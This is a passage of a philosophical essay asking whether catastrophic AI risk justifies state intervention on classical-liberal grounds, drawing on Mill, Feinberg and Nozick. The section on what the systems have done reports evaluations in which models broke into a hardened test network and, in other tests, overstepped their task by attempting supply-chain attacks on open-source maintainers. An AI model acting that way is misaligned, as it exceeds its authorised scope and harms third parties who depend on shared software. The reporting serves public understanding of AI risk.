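# Does catastrophic AI risk justify state intervention on classical-liberal grounds?

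## What classical liberals allow the state to do, and what AI is said to threaten

Classical liberalism is the political tradition that puts individual liberty, private property and markets first and limits the state to a few tasks. Classical liberals disagree about which tasks, but nearly all include protecting people from one another. In recent years many AI researchers have warned that the most capable AI systems could kill very large numbers of people, either because someone deliberately uses them to do so or through the systems' own actions. If the warning is sound, preventing those deaths seems to fall under the state's task of protection, but intervention is harder to justify because the harm has not happened.

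Suppose a company trains an AI system that might help somebody kill millions of people. The company has bought its computers, hired its staff by consent and defrauded no one. The system has harmed nobody and perhaps never will. Officials want to stop the company from finishing or releasing it, and if the company refuses, they will eventually send officers who can make arrests. What entitles them to do that?

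### Three families of view

The broad classical liberals give the state the most room. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), gave it three duties: defence against other countries, courts of justice, and public works that no private person could build at a profit. Smith also accepted some limits on trade for everyone's safety, and compared a ban on banks issuing very small notes to the laws that require party walls to keep fire from spreading between houses. Such laws bind builders before they have caused any harm. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that preventing harm to others is the only ground for coercing an adult. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), saw no threat to a competitive economy in banning certain poisons or requiring precautions in their use. Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), allowed some state action against "neighbourhood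 effects", such as the pollution of a stream, but wanted the loss of freedom from each new intervention counted against it. All four leave room for the state to stop the AI company, though they would argue about how real the danger is and how badly officials would handle it.

Minimal-state libertarians allow the state to do much less. Their best-known text is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that his minimal state protects rights of life, liberty, property and contract, and may not redistribute income, make people moral or protect them from themselves. Writers often call this the night-watchman state. The novelist and essayist Ayn Rand set nearly the same limits. She allowed the state police, armed forces and courts, and held that government may use force only against those who use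 it first. On either version, officials may not intervene just because safer AI would benefit the public. They need to show that an AI company is violating somebody's rights, or is about to.

Anarcho-capitalists go further and want competing private firms to supply even protection and courts. The economist Murray Rothbard argued for this from individual rights, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critique partly led Nozick to try to defend the minimal state. David Friedman, Milton Friedman's son, argued for it in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), mainly from its expected results. Without a state, there would be no officials to send against the company, but anarcho-capitalists accept self-defence and let people hire others to defend them. If building the system counts as a threat, a private protection firm could in principle use force against the company. Abolishing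 the state therefore changes who may use force but doesn't settle when they may use it, which is the hardest question in the AI case.

### Rights and consequences

A second division, which runs across the three families, is between classical liberals who start from rights that people hold whatever the results and those who favour liberty for its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* separates the natural-rights doctrine of John Locke and Nozick from "instrumental" arguments, which appeal to incentives, administrative costs and the limits of human knowledge. Rothbard argued for anarchism from natural rights, while David Friedman argued for it from its consequences. Hayek and Milton Friedman, often listed among the influences on Nozick, did not favour natural-rights theory.

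Nozick argued that it is wrong to burden some people so that others gain more. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist's today to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. But society is not a larger being that bears the burden and enjoys the gain. It consists of separate people with one life each, and to sacrifice one of them for the rest is to use that person. Rights therefore work as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however good the outcome.

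Under these constraints, the AI company cannot justify endangering bystanders by pointing to the diseases its system may cure, and officials cannot justify shutting a harmless company by pointing to the number of lives at stake elsewhere. Nozick left open whether the constraints hold even against what *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* calls catastrophic moral horror, an omission that matters more here than it did in 1974. The case for intervention then depends on whether the company is doing something to the bystanders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full self-ownership includes a right of prior restraint against a person who is about to violate one's rights, so a rights theorist can support intervention before anyone is harmed. But the theorist has no obvious way to treat a mere chance of harm. The same article reports the objection that if every speck of soot that lands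 on an unwilling neighbour violates a right, then almost all activity is forbidden, and self-ownership supplies no principled line between trivial and serious pollution. Small probabilities of death raise the same problem, which Nozick answers with a mix of prohibition and compensation.

Consequentialists have no such trouble with probability, because they weigh each outcome by how likely it is. The economist Charles Jones gives an example, though not a specifically libertarian one, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety policy. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of average US output per head (around $85,000). Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to fight Covid-19,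 which had a mortality of about 0.3%. Neither comparison assigns any value to future generations.

A consequence-based classical liberal would accept this kind of calculation but dispute its inputs, above all the assumption that the money or the rules would reduce the risk. A follower of Nozick would object to the calculation itself, because it leaves out who creates the danger and whether the people exposed to it agreed. It would justify the same spending against an asteroid, a danger no one created.

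### What the words mean

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from month to month. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of mass death or trillions of dollars in damage, and an *existential risk* is a chance of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many surveys do not clearly distinguish the two, which makes their results hard to compare.

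The danger comes in two forms. In *misuse*, a person deliberately does harm with an AI system, for example by having it help design a pathogen. In *loss of control*, the system itself causes harm, against the wishes of those who run it. A libertarian will want to know why the company should answer for misuse, since that is a stranger's crime. This objection doesn't apply to loss of control, because no stranger is involved.

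In economics, a *negative externality* is a cost that an activity imposes, without compensation, on people not involved in it, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. A *public good* is a benefit that a supplier cannot withhold from anyone and that one person's enjoyment does not use up, such as national defence. Both are a problem for a strict theory of self-ownership, because everyone might be better off if each person gave up a little of what they own, but nobody could get the consent of millions of people.

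Lawyers and economists distinguish *ex ante* rules, which apply before harm occurs, from *ex post* rules, which apply after it. A permit requirement for training large models would be ex ante, and liability for damages is ex post. Classical liberals usually prefer ex post rules because they leave people free until they have hurt somebody, but such rules work only if someone survives to sue.

### What the systems have done

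The strongest recent evidence of dangerous capability concerns computer break-ins. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of three OpenAI models on a "cyber range", a simulated company network built for practice attacks. Designers of earlier ranges often planted a weakness for the attacker to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this range, named Zero Energy, had no planted weakness and that its design had undergone a security review. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault ended the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18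 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 notes. The runs are therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version against a defended company, but better evidence of what a thief with a stolen copy, or a future developer with no interest in safeguards, could do. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

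The security firm Irregular also found a steep rise when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 39% on hard challenges and 63% on easy ones, compared with 17% and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite".

Capability of this sort bears mainly on misuse. For loss of control, the relevant evidence is whether systems do things that nobody told them to do. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. However, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which the model overstepped the limits of its task. A supply-chain attack tampers with a component that other people's software depends on,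 so one success can harm many people who have no dealings with the attacker. Both accounts can be true, because a model can overstep less often than its predecessor but more skilfully when it does.

These are real failures of control on a small scale, and they weaken the claim that loss of control is only a story. But they don't show how it would lead to millions of deaths. As Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, a dangerous capability must exist, somebody must deploy it, it must defeat the safeguards, and the damage must then reach everyone. Each step needs its own argument, and multiplying four guesses can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked.

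### What experts estimate

Nobody can observe how often AI catastrophes occur, so researchers ask experts how likely they are. The most-cited figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. In one version of its question, 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these figures and reports that the audience at the event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of about 50% on a similar question before the talk began. People who attend an event on extinction are not a representative sample, and the gap between the two results is a reason to be cautious about every poll in this field.

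Critics also attacked the 2023 survey, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that they worded the question four ways and got medians of 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. This addresses the worry about wording, but not the deeper worry that AI researchers, however skilled at building systems, may have no special ability to forecast the end of the world.

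A newer panel tries to do better by adding people with a record of accurate forecasting and by fixing the event more exactly. Between May and June 2026 the panel's organisers asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years. The answers depended heavily on the speed of progress, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows:

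| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, reports much higher numbers. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to produce catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. However, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and the list of risks included inequality and unemployment. A minimal-state libertarian would not count lost jobs as a rights violation, so a good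 part of this total would not justify force on that view.

People inside the AI companies have also given estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% in a September 2026 post that followed a colleague's resignation. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also list a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave no number but described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as quoted by Chivers (2026) in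 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, by contrast, has long treated the risk as close to zero.

A spread like that is hard to interpret. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support such percentages and that putting a number on the risk makes the estimates seem more reliable than they are. Free-market think tanks have similar doubts. Insiders may well know of weaknesses that outsiders cannot see, and 1,171 employees of frontier companies thought the danger serious enough to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development if the need arises. Their signatures are evidence of sincere worry among people whose pay depends on the technology, but they do not measure the risk. Extinction was not among the top ten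 concerns in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, though a researcher could worry most about something else and still think extinction 5% likely.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models learned partly from human writing about AI, so their answer probably adds little to what people had already said.

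How much the missing measurement matters depends on the kind of reason one is using. In a simplified version of Jones's model, the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk is roughly the value of the lives that spending could save, minus a correction for how poorly spending works. With a 1% risk over the next decade, half of it removable, and a remaining life worth about 120 years of consumption, the first term is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The correction is 0.2. The difference, 40% of income, is too large for the approximation to hold, and the full model gives 15.8%. With a risk of 0.08%, the forecasting panel's slow-progress median for 2030, the first term falls to about 0.05, which is less than the correction, so the best share is zero. The comparison is rough because the panel's figure covers fewer years than Jones's decade and refers to a disaster that many people would survive.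 Still, two medians from the same experts lead to opposite policies. The medians differ in the speed of AI progress they assume, which people can observe as it happens, unlike the probability of catastrophe.

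## Mill's harm principle and conduct that only risks harm

The AI company described at the start has hurt nobody, and the best-known classical-liberal rule about force concerns harm. In *On Liberty*, Mill proposes a single test for all compulsion by society, from legal penalties to the pressure of public opinion. Society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Other people may argue or plead with him for his own good, but they may not force him.

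Philosophers call this the harm principle. Under it, officials may stop the company only to protect people outside it, not to save its investors from a foolish bet or its engineers from a dangerous job they chose. Whether a chance of harm to those outsiders is enough depends on how Mill treated risk, and his text is fairly clear on that.

### Risk in Mill's text

In chapter 4 Mill discusses people whose vices hurt mainly themselves. He thinks nobody deserves punishment simply for being drunk, but a soldier or policeman who is drunk on duty does. The policeman is punishable even though he may well get through the night without incident. Mill generalizes that a case leaves "the province of liberty" whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public.

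In the next paragraph, Mill contrasts definite risk with "merely contingent" injury, the loss society suffers when somebody breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person except himself. A man who drinks away his talents, for example, deprives society of work he might have done, and Mill thinks society can bear that loss for the sake of freedom. "Definite" therefore does not mean "highly probable", and Mill sets no minimum probability here. A vague complaint that AI is bad for society would still fail the test, but an engineered pathogen would kill particular people, even if nobody could name them in advance, and Mill expressly counts risks to the public. Riley, in *John Stuart Mill*, notes that commentators usually take Mill to forbid regulating anything that poses no definite risk to others, but adds that this is not the only possible reading.

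In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill says that only damage to other people's interests, or "probability of damage", can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination hurts the losers, but Mill thinks society should leave the winner alone unless he used force, fraud or treachery. The same would apply to an AI company that ruins its competitors. Ten's *Mill on Liberty* (1980) gives another reason for restraint, that interference sometimes does more harm than the conduct it stops.

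Preventing harm is therefore necessary to justify coercion, but not sufficient. *Harm Principles*, by Edwards, lists some other conditions, including that a law must be clear and public, must not apply retroactively, and must respect basic rights such as privacy and free expression. Edwards also points out that Mill's rule concerns the purpose of coercion, and a purpose cannot by itself create a reason to coerce, only remove an objection. A government that restricts AI companies to prevent mass death has answered the charge that it is enforcing its own tastes or helping its friends, but it still has to show that the restriction is worth having.

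### The sale of poisons

Mill's most detailed discussion of a dangerous product is about poison. He first grants that governments may take precautions against crime as well as punish it, and that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in. But he thinks the preventive function is "far more liable to be abused" than the punishing one. The state must at least point to something that somebody did when it punishes, whereas an official who wants to restrict a freedom can truthfully say that it makes some crime easier, because almost any legitimate freedom does. Cars help bank robbers escape, and chemistry lessons help people who want to make bombs. Mill's warning applies especially to a general-purpose AI system, since an official could describe nearly any use of it as practice for some offence.

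Mill says the state would be right to ban the manufacture and sale of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them as well as murderers. He accepts the milder measure of requiring a warning label, because no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

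Mill favours a register of poison sales. He bases it on what Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", such as the signatures and witnesses required for a contract so that proof exists if a dispute arises later. The seller would ask what the buyer wanted the poison for and record the answer, along with the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and exactly what was sold and how much. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. These rules would inconvenience honest buyers very little but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

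Mill says that restrictions on the sale of poison infringe the buyer's liberty, not the producer's or the seller's. He considers trade "a social act" that therefore falls within society's jurisdiction. His case for leaving producers alone rests on results, since free trade gives better and cheaper goods. He accepts licences for places that sell alcohol to drink on the premises, because offences often start there, and would let the authorities withdraw a licence after repeated breaches of the peace. But he rejects limiting the number of such places just to make drink harder to get, since that would inconvenience everyone because a few people abuse it. An AI company that appeals to Mill against a safety rule thus needs to show that the rule doesn't work or that it burdens the company's customers. The company's own freedom to do business counts for much less with Mill than it would with Nozick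 or Rand.

### Weighing gravity against probability

Mill offers no method for comparing a small chance of an enormous harm with a large chance of a minor one. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to supply one in *Harm to Others* (1984). Under his rule, the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may prohibit conduct that risks it. Legislators then weigh the danger against the conduct's value, both to the person engaging in it and to others. An ambulance driver and a street racer may be equally likely to hit a pedestrian at a given speed, but only the ambulance driver has a good reason to drive that fast.

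In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) summarizes his earlier book and explains why the harm principle needs rules for applying it. Without them, it is too vague to guide legislators on moderately probable harms, or on harms that the state can prevent only by harming somebody else. Feinberg admits that the principle no longer appears neutral once these rules are added. Legislators have to judge how much it is worth to get new medicines sooner, or to be free to build what one likes, so two legislators who agree about the danger of an AI system can still disagree about the law. *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* raises the same difficulty about Covid-19, because a government cannot work out from the harm principle how much restriction a given level of risk justifies.

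How permanent the harm is should also affect the weighing. The legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that it is reasonable to take greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than against mild ones that can heal, and that American negligence law does not reflect this clearly enough. Extinction is the most extreme irreparable harm because no one would survive to repair it.

Feinberg's principle also limits how the state may prevent harm. According to *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* (Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues, 2024), the principle supports a criminal law if the law would probably be effective in preventing harm and no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. If a register would prevent as many poisonings as a ban while restricting people less, the ban fails this test however deadly the poison is.

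### Does exposure to risk count as harm?

Most risky acts hurt nobody. If the state may restrict only conduct that does harm, it seems to have no authority over a reckless company that happens to harm no one. Some philosophers avoid this result by arguing that exposing people to risk is itself a harm.

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) rejects that solution. In its main example, Shooter creeps into the room of her sleeping housemate, Target, and plays Russian roulette with her. The gun does not fire, and Shooter never does it again. Everyone should agree that what Shooter did matters morally. But on the usual account, an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and Target, who sleeps through it, is no worse off.

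Bowen also argues that counting risk as a harm gives implausible totals. If an attacker exposes one person to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance, and both get the shock, their injuries are the same. But if the shock counts as 100 units of harm and the risks as 50 and 25, the first victim has suffered 150 units and the second 125. Claire Finkelstein, who thinks that risk is harmful, replies that once the shock occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen answers that this is no more plausible, because the shock would then leave the first victim only 50 units worse off and the second 75.

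Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defends the opposite view for risks that people impose in order to do harm. If someone fires at a person in a coma and misses, the shot neither frightens her nor interferes with her plans. Placani holds that it still harms her, because the shooter treats her as a target and so damages her interest in dignity. Placani thinks reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but does not work out which ones do. The argument therefore clearly covers a terrorist who uses an AI system to plan an attack, but not a company that trains the system in the hope of curing diseases, at least without further work on recklessness.

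I think the dispute over whether risk is itself a harm matters less for Mill than it first appears to, because his principle concerns society's purpose in using force. A policeman who seizes Shooter's arm is trying to prevent a death, even if the risk is not itself a harm and the chamber is empty. Bowen instead reads Mill as requiring that the restricted conduct would have been harmful, and on that reading the policeman would need to know whether the chamber was loaded. Mill's passage about definite risk favours the first reading, which permits more intervention.

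Bowen suggests that people have a right not to be in a position where others could easily have harmed them. Someone in that position is like a ball balanced on the tip of a cone, which is in danger even if it never falls. This explains what Shooter did wrong without calling it harm, but it relies on a theory of rights. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy takes it as clear that some risks require the consent of those exposed to them and that governments may punish people for imposing certain risks, but considers it hard to find a theory of rights that accommodates these judgments.

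*The Harm Principle and Corporate Welfare*, by Cohen, gives the most restrictive version of the harm principle. Cohen argues that government should leave a business alone unless it "causes, or is about to cause, harm". Since no other reason justifies intervention, the state also may not tax people to subsidise companies. This would rule out grants to AI developers as well as most of the rules that bind them. Cohen is less strict about risk than "about to" suggests, however, and borrows a definition from Feinberg under which a person can harm others by wrongfully creating "the danger" of an adverse effect on their interests. Cohen's view could therefore allow some restrictions on dangerous AI work, but only after someone had shown that creating the danger was wrongful.

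### Training, releasing and selling access

Outsiders do not normally use a model while a company is training it, so the danger to them comes from theft, from the model escaping the company's control, or from what the company later does with it. Mill's permission to stop a person who is evidently preparing a crime does not apply, because the company is not preparing one. Cohen's "about to" also fits badly, because other people's decisions usually come between the training and any injury.

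Regulators also face a timing problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for government rules, defined frontier AI by its potential for dangerous capabilities. It acknowledged that officials would then have to judge how likely a model was to have those capabilities before they knew whether the rules applied. Some of its authors preferred to cover any developer that aims at new and broad capabilities. That rule would be simpler to apply, but it weakens the link to harm, and without that link Mill's principle gives no reason to intervene.

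Requiring precautions during training is easier to defend than banning training. Mill thought the state could in principle impose sanitary rules and protections for workers in dangerous trades, and a duty to guard a model against theft is a similar rule. The break-in tests described earlier, in which a model defeated a hardened network, suggest that a stolen copy could do serious damage. On Feinberg's scale, even a modest chance of theft could then justify requiring good security. To justify a ban, officials would need evidence that such precautions are not enough, and they would have to weigh the innocent uses the ban would prevent.

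Releasing a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it behaves, is different because it is irreversible. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Mill's register depends on a seller who meets each buyer, but a developer could record only the first people to download the file, not those who get it from them. The state must therefore choose between permitting release, delaying it for tests, and forbidding it.

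Mill's remarks on poison count against forbidding the release of open weights, since researchers and small firms have many innocent uses for them. But Mill was writing about a product that kills a few people at a time. If good evidence showed that a particular model would let an amateur start an epidemic, Feinberg's weighing could support a ban on releasing that model, provided no milder measure would work as well. It would not support a general ban on open weights, because most models pose no such danger.

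Suppose a company keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, and a customer asks how a dangerous pathogen spreads. This is close to Mill's poison shop. The customer may be a nurse, a vaccine researcher or a novelist. The company can record who the customer is, when the conversation took place and what the model supplied, and it can ask about the purpose of the more dangerous requests. An employer or university could vouch for the customer in place of Mill's third person. The harm principle limits only coercion, so a company may do all this voluntarily. Mill's argument supports a law requiring these steps, so long as honest customers can still get what they need without much trouble.

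The argument does not support barring everyone from asking about pathogens or requiring a professional certificate for every biology question. Mill rejected a similar certificate rule for poisons. But he accepted a special legal restriction on a man who had already committed violence when drunk, and by the same reasoning the state could bar a customer convicted of attempted poisoning. If a customer's questions made it evident that an attack was coming, anyone could intervene.

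The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a record of AI conversations may show what somebody reads, fears and believes, whereas a poison register records only a purchase, so the AI record is a greater intrusion on liberty than the one Mill had to consider. Second, the register works mainly by making detection likely. That deters someone who would kill for money and wants to live to spend it, but it does much less to deter someone who is willing to die in the attack, and catching the culprit afterwards does little good if millions are dead. For the few requests that could contribute directly to such an attack, a record is probably not enough, and the case for refusing strangers outright has to rest on Feinberg's weighing of the gravity of the harm.

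### Tiny chances of vast harm

On Feinberg's scale, the graver a harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify restrictions. A large enough harm therefore seems to justify them at any probability above zero. Anyone who can imagine how an activity might lead to human extinction could demand a ban on it. Prevention would then become a reason to restrict every freedom, as Mill feared, and officials could claim to be following the harm principle.

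Permitting every risk below a certain probability ignores how much is at stake. If the cut-off were anywhere near the one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette, it would permit a 5% chance of killing everyone. A cut-off is appealing because it permits everyday acts such as making toast. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* puts the risk that making toast kills a neighbour in a fire at something like one in billions, and nobody has a right that others give up toast. Feinberg's *de minimis* rule, which tells legislators to disregard trifles, does not help, because it concerns minor harms rather than small chances of serious harm.

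In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) finds a similar problem in theories that give one kind of reason absolute priority over others. When harm is only probable, such theories may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. A rule against killing that covers only acts that are certain to cause death almost never applies, and one that covers every act with some chance of causing death forbids nearly everything. A cut-off between the two has odd results. Suppose the cut-off is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a company releases ten models that each carry an independent chance of 0.5%. The rule permits every release, but together they carry a nearly 5% chance of catastrophe. Feinberg's scale avoids this problem because it has no cut-off, but that also leaves it open to abuse.

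A better reply is to apply the scale to the restriction as well. Someone who can imagine a remote path from AI to extinction can also imagine one from a ban to extinction, perhaps because the banned system would have stopped a plague. Speculation alone therefore gives no reason to favor or oppose a ban, and whoever wants the restriction needs evidence that the danger is greater without it. Feinberg also requires that the law probably work, so the size of a disaster cannot justify a law that would do nothing to prevent it.

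This reply depends on evidence that is often poor. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that people almost never know the relevant probabilities completely, and that experts have made mistakes. An estimate that a new technology has a one in a billion chance of causing disaster is therefore hard to believe, because the analyst is far more likely than that to have made an error. The possibility of error should trouble someone who dismisses a danger as negligible at least as much as someone who warns of it.

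The forecasting panel's lowest median estimate, for a scenario of slow AI progress up to 2030, was a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so the estimate amounts to at least 640,000 expected deaths. If it is even roughly right, the argument for precautions does not depend on extreme improbabilities. However, the estimate covers AI development everywhere, while the harm principle has to justify coercing a particular company for what its own conduct threatens. A company responsible for one-hundredth of the danger would account for 6,400 expected deaths, still far more than most governments would tolerate from a chemical plant. But if its rivals would build the same system a month later, stopping that company alone might save almost nobody. Feinberg thought that harms to which many people contribute called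 for rules between blanket permission and blanket prohibition. For AI, this favours precautions that bind every developer over an order against one.

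## Nozick on risky acts: forbid, permit with compensation, or pay for the risk

Feinberg lets legislators weigh an AI system's danger against its value, but a natural-rights theorist's side constraints rule that out. Nozick (1974) devoted most of chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to risky acts, which may violate someone's rights or turn out to be harmless.

Nozick comes to the problem through private punishment. He imagines a place without a state, where most people pay a protection firm and a few "independents" punish wrongdoers themselves. An independent who decides guilt by reading tea leaves may easily punish an innocent client of the firm. The firm would like to stop him beforehand, but the independent can answer that the client is guilty, so punishing him violates nobody's rights. Settling the dispute requires knowing when a mere risk justifies force, which officials who want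 to stop an AI company also need to know.

### Why payment is not always enough

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around that person. An act that crosses the line without consent is a *boundary crossing*. A legal system can forbid such an act, punishing whoever does it and making them pay for the damage. Or it can permit the act as long as the crosser pays *full compensation*, enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. The second option raises the question of why a legal system should forbid any crossing if victims never end up worse off.

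Part of the answer is that some offenders escape. Suppose the authorities catch an offender with probability p. If caught, he loses K, which combines the damages, the bill for the investigation and the misery of a trial. If he escapes, he gains G. He can expect to profit whenever p × K is less than (1 − p) × G. With a 10% chance of capture and a gain of $1,000, the offence is profitable on average for any K below $9,000. An AI company could be in this position if its model helped somebody make a pathogen and investigators could not trace the help.

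Nozick thinks the division of the gains matters too. If one person would pay up to $500 to cross another's land and the owner would accept $100, they can agree on any price in between. A system that lets people cross first and pay full compensation later sets the price at $100, so the whole gain goes to the crosser. The fair amount would be the price they would have agreed on, which he calls *market compensation*, but only actual bargaining can reliably reveal it. An AI company that put the public in danger and paid only the minimum people would have accepted would likewise keep the whole gain.

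Nozick's most original argument concerns fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises the same $2,000, he will spend the month jumping at noises. People do not fear the temporary loss of a car in this way if they know they will be fully compensated. A system that permits frightening acts also frightens many people who never become victims, and nobody pays them for their fear. He concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts.

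Nozick admits that this argument is weak. He cannot explain why people fear an event that will leave them no worse off overall, and he suspects that people who grew up among random attacks might get used to them. Fear is also a poor guide to the danger of AI, because people can be terrified of a harmless system they have read about and won't fear a deadly one if its makers keep it secret.

Lastly, some injuries, most obviously death, may be impossible to compensate for. A rule that permits boundary crossings only with full compensation would then not permit crossings that cause such injuries.

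Nozick permits some crossings without prior consent, because people cause accidents despite the best intentions and a strict ban would lose all the benefits of acts whose victims cannot be identified or consulted in advance. He requires compensation afterwards, and allows such crossings only where getting consent first is impossible or very expensive. An AI developer meets that condition, since it cannot negotiate with eight billion people. But meeting it is not sufficient, and an act that people fear and that may kill them still fails on the other grounds.

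### The threshold problem

So far the victim's loss has been certain. For a risk, Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He considers a formula under which an act violates a person's rights if

probability of harm × size of harm ≥ a fixed value.

The fixed value is the same for all acts, so a graver harm reaches it at a lower probability, much as in Feinberg's rule. The value is hard to choose. The natural choice is the smallest harm that violates a person's rights when it is certain to happen, but in the tradition of Locke, even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

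Some arithmetic, which is not Nozick's, shows how strict this threshold would be. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure US agencies use, then a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of one cent. A penny threshold would therefore forbid making toast, if the earlier estimate of its fire risk to a neighbour is right. Using the value of a pin, say a tenth of a cent, would lower the limit to one in ten billion, and since the tradition counts even the smallest theft as a violation, the limit could fall arbitrarily close to zero. Raising the threshold to $100 would permit making toast, but it would also let anyone steal $99. Nozick concludes that it is hard to see a principled way for a natural-rights theory to draw the line. He suggests in a footnote that it may be a mistake to start from probabilities and that some other consideration might sort risky acts better,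 but he adds that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of that kind.

The formula also counts expected harm to one person at a time, which makes extinction less special than most writers on AI assume. Suppose an AI project has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. A consequentialist would count about eight million expected deaths. For a follower of Nozick, eight billion people each have a complaint about a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and the fact that everyone else would die too doesn't make anyone's complaint stronger.

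Imposing a 0.1% risk of death on people is equivalent to forcing each of them to play Russian roulette once with a thousand-chamber gun. Nozick notes that mines and railways also expose passers-by to a risk at least as great as that of roulette with some number of chambers. He says a society might permit mines and railways because they are valuable and forbid the roulette because it isn't, but he finds nobody in a stateless world with the authority to make that judgment.

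### Three rules for a 0.1% chance of extinction

Since the theory draws no line, Nozick lists three ways to treat an act that risks crossing a boundary:

1. Forbid it and punish it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
2. Permit it, provided that the person who does it compensates those whose boundaries it actually crosses.
3. Permit it, provided that the person who does it compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not the harm occurs.

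Suppose that the project is harmless except for the 0.1% danger, and that this danger comes from the AI system's own actions rather than a later user's crime, which would complicate the case.

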